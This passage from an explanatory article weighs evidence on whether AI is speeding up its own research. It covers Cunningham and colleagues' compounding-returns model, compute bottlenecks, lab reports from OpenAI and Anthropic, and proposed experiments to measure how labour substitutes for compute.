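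The effect so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported producing about four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

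The cost of experiments could lower this estimate further, because the fourfold gain applies to labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and r is 0, four times as much labour multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point. A negative r would make the gain smaller still.

The threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithms get three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

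The paper concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way but that the feedback is getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who also worked on the paper, wrote that the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, data or compute was not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic

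OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of its coding agents, but its compute had also grown a great deal, so the effects of the two can't be separated from these figures.

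AI labour uses compute as well. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using models worth more than $600 a day at public prices. That would rent an H100 for about 133 hours at Nebius' price. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but its agents and experiments still compete for chips. The 2024 interviews left out this competition by giving the AI copies their own chips.

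An unplanned restriction at OpenAI suggests that researchers quickly find uses for spare GPUs. On 7 August, the company moved all work on its Astra model into more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. This supports the interviewee who described a backlog of jobs. However, it doesn't show how valuable the substitute experiments were, and a company with plenty of GPUs might prefer to keep them busy anyway.

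Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, similarly argues that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, so people increasingly have to decide which experiments are worth running. If AI systems eventually do all the research, Anthropic expects the availability of compute, or the speed of finding more efficient algorithms, to determine how fast research advances. Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law and gives an example from its own work, where code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

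One of Anthropic's examples shows how well labour can replace compute in small experiments. Two researchers spent about a week studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so finding a method that did would probably have required larger and more expensive experiments.

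### Which data could settle it

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where researchers, forecasters and policy experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new measurements may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works.

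Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing the assumption about compute directly. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams get, then measure their progress. More cheaply, it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Answers about doubling would have to be very precise to distinguish between values of r. With a = 0.5, twice the labour on the same compute raises output by 41% if r is 0, 38% if r is −0.4 and 33% if r is −1, and no manager can judge a team's progress that precisely. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 3.2, 2.4 and 1.8 respectively, and these differences are much easier to detect. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people to test this, but they could give it ten times as many AI agents and keep its GPU budget for experiments fixed.
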